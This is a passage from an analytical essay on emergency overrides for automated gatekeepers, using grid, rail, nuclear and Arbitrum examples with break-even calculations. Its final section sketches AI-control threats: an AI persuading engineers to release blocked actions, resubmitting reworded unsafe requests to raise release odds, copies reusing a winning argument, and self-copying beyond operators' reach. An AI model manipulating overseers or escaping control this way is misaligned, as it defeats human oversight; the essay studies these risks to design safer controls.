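Suppose a gatekeeper on the power grid blocks 1,000 actions in an ordinary year, and only 10 of the blocks are false. The engineers judge well. They release 90 percent of the false blocks and only 5 percent of the correct ones:

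10 × 0.90 = 9 right releases

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 wrong releases

The override produces 5.5 wrong releases for every right one. It therefore reduces total harm only if leaving a false block in place does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a wrong release. On a power grid, a wrong release usually does more harm than a false block.

If a storm makes the world model inaccurate and 200 of the next 1,000 blocks are false, engineers with the same skill would make 180 right releases and 40 wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to right releases falls to 0.22, so the override does more good than harm even if a wrong release does four times as much harm as a false block.

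In general, if f is the share of blocks that are false, r the share of false blocks that people release and w the share of correct blocks that they release, the break-even ratio is

w(1 − f) / (r × f)

| Situation | False blocks per 1,000 | Right releases | Wrong releases | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 5.5 |
| Crisis, same judgment | 200 | 180 | 40 | 0.22 |
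| Crisis, worse judgment (r = 60%, w = 30%) | 200 | 120 | 240 | 2 |
| Ordinary year, better evidence (w = 0.5%) | 10 | 9 | 4.95 | 0.55 |

The share of false blocks matters so much because even a small error rate on 990 correct blocks produces more releases than a high success rate on 10 false ones. In the ordinary year, an engineer who released blocks at random would make, on average, 99 wrong releases for every right one, however many blocks they released.

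The third row is probably closer to a real crisis than the second. The storm that makes the world model unreliable also tires the engineers, leaves them short of time, and may damage the meters they depend on. In this example, the engineers' worse judgment cancels most of the benefit of having more false blocks to lift.

Quiet periods can harm judgment too. Pachl writes that people with too little to do lose track of the situation and make more mistakes when they return to the task. He notes that recent German accidents caused by dispatchers' errors almost always happened at small, dull posts. An engineer whose gatekeeper is right 99 percent of the time could spend months with almost no decisions to make, then have ten minutes to make a hard one.

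A power company could measure its engineers' judgment in drills, using blocks it already knows to be correct or mistaken. It would need many of them, because an engineer who wrongly released none of 60 correct blocks could still have a true error rate of nearly 5 percent. The results would also overstate the engineers' judgment if the drills were calm, as the radio training of the dispatcher at Bad Aibling was.

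Improving the gatekeeper is often better than loosening the override. Pachl makes this argument about railways, where critics complain about delays caused by the precautions taken after a fault. He replies that if procedures meant for rare faults noticeably affect the service, the problem is that faults are far too common. A better world model would likewise reduce false blocks, which would make the override less useful. The FAA reasoned similarly when it withdrew the Airbus emergency procedure from aircraft with new vanes and software.

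### Harm that people can undo

The remaining question is what a wrong release costs. Suppose it costs k times as much as a false block. With engineers who release 90 percent of false blocks and 5 percent of correct ones, the override pays only if the share of false blocks is above

k / (18 + k)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is about 5 percent. It rises to 36 percent if a wrong release is 10 times as harmful, and to 85 percent if it is 100 times as harmful. Even the crisis, with 20 percent false blocks, would then fall far short of justifying an override.

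If one wrong release does as much harm as 100 false blocks, the 40 wrong releases in the crisis do as much harm as 4,000 false blocks, while the override lifts only 180. The override would again do more good than harm only if engineers could reverse more than 95.5 percent of wrong releases before those releases did any damage.

The Lufthansa crew could experiment because they could switch an air data unit back on if turning it off did not help. Arbitrum's council also had a chance to recover from a mistake in May 2026. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, any attack using the flaw in the governance contracts would have had to wait seven days in a queue, and the council could have repaired the damage afterward. The engineer in the storm has no such chance once a wrong switching action has started a blackout.

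### Four ways to design the exception

A gatekeeper with no override and a safe fallback is the simplest design, and it leaves no override holder to bribe, frighten or persuade. The Hudson landing supports this design, because the hard limit protected an overloaded pilot. But a fallback that does nothing new can still be dangerous. At Chernobyl the emergency shutdown had become dangerous, and on the Lufthansa flight the stall protection itself put the aircraft into a dive. In the storm, the fallback protects the power lines by cutting off people who may need electricity to stay alive. A designer could ask whether running the fallback until the specification is properly repaired would seriously harm anyone. The answer is usually no for an AI that writes software, so its gatekeeper can do without an override, but it is often yes for a power grid in winter.

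Exceptions written into the specification suit emergencies that engineers can foresee. The 50-degree rule after Three Mile Island is the best support for this, because a rule based on a measurement should cause fewer wrong releases. Suppose a list of exceptions covers only 6 of the 10 false blocks in the ordinary year and wrongly releases 0.5 percent of the correct blocks. The result is 6 right releases and about 5 wrong ones, a much better ratio than the engineers achieved using their own judgment.

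In the crisis, the same list might cover only 20 of the 200 false blocks, because the people who wrote it did not foresee the storm. It would cause just 4 wrong releases but leave 180 false blocks. The NRC had to amend its ban on overrides because it, too, had not foreseen every situation. Chernobyl's list of permitted bypasses was badly analysed, which is another reason for caution about this design.

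Letting one person override the system, with a review afterward, is the fastest way to handle an unforeseen emergency. It works well for opening an unconscious patient's file, where delay is usually worse than a loss of privacy. But at Bad Aibling and Vanderbilt, one person's mistake killed people before anyone could review it.

Later review also depends on someone doing it. American health privacy rules place a general duty on hospitals to have procedures to "regularly review" audit logs and access reports, as Connecting for Health's *Auditing Access to and Use of a Health Information Exchange* (2006) points out. But such review is hard to do usefully where exceptions are as routine as in the hospital system that Rostad and Edsberg studied.

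Nuclear regulators start their review during the emergency. Under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant that has made its first call must keep the line open if the NRC asks. It must also immediately report whether its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour that staff do not understand. This last requirement is valuable because operators can report being puzzled without admitting a mistake. The NRC also stations at least two inspectors at each plant, so some of the reviewers already know the equipment.

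The rank of the person who approves a departure can vary with the danger. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* gives newer reactors an emergency exception with the same two conditions as the older one. Normally a senior operator must approve the departure or, in designs that rely less on human action, a generally licensed operator. A certified fuel handler can approve it once a plant has closed permanently and removed its fuel from the reactor. A power company could similarly let a shift engineer release an action that affects one street, but require someone more senior to release one that affects a whole region.

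A quorum protects against one rash or corrupt person and, if its members judge independently, against honest mistakes. Suppose two engineers, each as skilled as before, must agree. If they judge independently, they release 81 percent of false blocks and 0.25 percent of correct ones, and in the ordinary year the ratio drops from 5.5 to 0.31. But if half of the correct blocks that mislead the first engineer also mislead the second, the ratio is about 3.1.

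Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* addresses a different kind of dependence, in which council members belong to the same organisation. It recommends that voters elect no more than three members from any one organisation. Blocking a decision that needs nine of the twelve votes takes four members, so an organisation with three can neither force a decision nor block one alone. The limit reduces the risk that members act together out of shared loyalty, but members from different organisations can still make the same mistake, and the attackers who deceived Drift's council did not rely on its members sharing an employer.

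The quorum's main weakness is its speed. On 13 October 2025, Arbitrum's council dealt with a software fault that could have made the network's computers disagree. The Arbitrum Foundation alerted the members at 12:23 p.m., and by 12:45 it had arranged an emergency meeting that eleven of the twelve could join. The transactions were ready to sign at 1:48 and took effect at 2:30, just over two hours after the alert. The repair in May 2026 took 66 hours, but carrying out the transaction once it was ready took only the last 40 minutes, compared with 42 minutes in October.

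A power company could save time by preparing releases in advance and keeping several engineers on duty, but probably not enough time to deal with an overheated line. For decisions that can wait a few hours, a small quorum may be a good compromise between one person and a full vote. In a reply on the Arbitrum Foundation's forum, Robby Greenfield contrasted the council's freeze with the response at Aave, where governance was too slow to adjust the lending rules before the damage from the same theft spread.

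### When an override becomes general authority

The worry that whoever holds the override holds the real authority is right about some overrides and wrong about others. The nurse at Vanderbilt could open a drawer and the dispatcher at Bad Aibling could send a train past a signal. Both powers were deadly, but neither let its holder govern a hospital or a railway. An override comes close to general authority when it has most of these features:

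- its scope has no limit;
- the holder decides whether there is an emergency;
- it does not expire, or the holder can renew it alone;
- the holder controls the review.

Article 48 had nearly all of them, although it listed which rights the president could suspend. American national emergencies have the second and third, but each gives the president only certain powers set out in law, and courts can review how he uses them.

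Arbitrum's council is harder to classify. It can carry out any software upgrade without delay, so its scope is practically unlimited. The Arbitrum DAO's constitution sets a loose test, allowing the council to use its emergency powers only in a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that threatens a chain the DAO governs. The attackers in April 2026 deceived a bridge's verifier and did not break Arbitrum, so it was debatable whether the theft qualified, and the council itself decided. The constitution also requires a report on why each emergency action was justified. The Arbitrum Foundation's account, published after the freeze, describes the method in detail but does not explain how the theft met the test.

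The council does have outside reviewers, the token holders. They elect half its members each year and can remove a member early if turnout is high enough and at least five-sixths of the votes cast are in favour. They can also abolish the emergency power, but the full procedure normally takes at least 42 days. The council could in principle rewrite the voting contracts in that time, so the check depends partly on its members' restraint.

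The features also affect one another. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* compares countries using an index that adds up six scores for emergency powers. Adding scores is reasonable for comparing many constitutions, but it can mislead someone designing a single override. Parliament's right to reject decrees would count in favour of Article 48, yet Hindenburg could make that right much less useful by dissolving parliament.

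Authority is therefore a matter of degree. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* argues similarly, against Schmitt, that theorists should replace the sharp division between norm and exception with a continuous range of risks and powers. A right to release one refused command, under conditions that someone else checks, is near the harmless end of that range, while a right to suspend the gatekeeper for as long as the holder thinks necessary is near the opposite end.

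### What makes a gatekeeper rigid

The opposite worry, that a gatekeeper without an override is dangerously rigid, is strongest when the fallback does harm and nobody can correct the specification in time. Several design choices increase the danger. A specification may count harm from action but not from inaction, as Dalrymple's example does. The gatekeeper may refuse without giving a reason, so people have to guess why, as the dispatcher with the dark panel did. It may also be unable to detect that its readings are wrong, as the A321's computers were after two vanes froze.

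Designers can fix much of this without letting anyone release a blocked action. They can count the harm done by the fallback, report the reason for each refusal and give the checker independent sensors. They can also add a slower procedure for false blocks that are costly but not dangerous. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes one for American reactors. If a plant unexpectedly breaks a licence condition, and obeying it would force a shutdown with no benefit to health or safety, the regulator can decide not to enforce it.

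This reserves the emergency exception for real danger. On the grid, a regulator could take a few hours to approve a longer but harmless switching plan, while the engineer on duty could act alone only to protect life. If every inconvenience counts as an emergency, the engineers will soon use the override as routinely as the Norwegian hospital staff used theirs.

Some unforeseen emergencies would remain, so the worry is justified for systems like a winter power grid, where delay can kill people. There is much less reason to worry where the fallback only wastes time or money.

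### Where the analogies fail for AI

The dispatcher at Bad Aibling gave two substitute signals in about two minutes, but an AI controller that issues one command a second would issue 3,600 during a one-hour suspension of its gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper would have correctly blocked one command in a thousand, three or four harmful commands would go through. A suspension should therefore end after a set number of commands as well as a set time, much as the override on European trains ends after a certain distance.

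Fast systems also need a fast way to refuse unsafe demands. The eCFR rules let newer reactors follow the grid's changing demand for power only if an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that threatens safety. The automatic system can refuse without a human decision, but a departure from the licence requires one. An AI gatekeeper could work the same way, stopping actions automatically but requiring a person to release them.

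A second difference is that an AI can try to persuade people. A relay, a frozen vane or a pressure gauge can mislead them, but it does not adapt to what they believe. The calculation above uses a fixed 5 percent error rate, which an AI could raise. Even at 5 percent, an AI could resubmit the same unsafe action with slightly different wording. If each request has a separate 5 percent chance of release, the chance that someone has released the action after 14 requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. A company could treat all versions of an action as one request, but it would have to recognise when differently worded proposals would have the same effect.

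The same AI model may also run in many places, so if an argument persuades one engineer to release an unsafe action, copies of the model could use it on engineers at other companies the same night. By contrast, the nurse's mistake at Vanderbilt did not make a nurse elsewhere more likely to repeat it.

The most important difference is how bad an irreversible mistake could be. The accidents at Bad Aibling and Three Mile Island were terrible or very costly, but afterward people still controlled the railway and the reactor and could change the rules. An AI that used a mistaken release to copy itself beyond its operators' reach might leave nobody able to switch the gatekeeper back on. If that mistake did a million times as much harm as a false block, engineers with the skill assumed here should have an override only if more than 99.998 percent of blocks were false, and a gatekeeper wrong that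 often would be useless anyway. For actions that could let an AI escape control, it is safer to have no emergency release, even though the grid engineer may need one for a substation.
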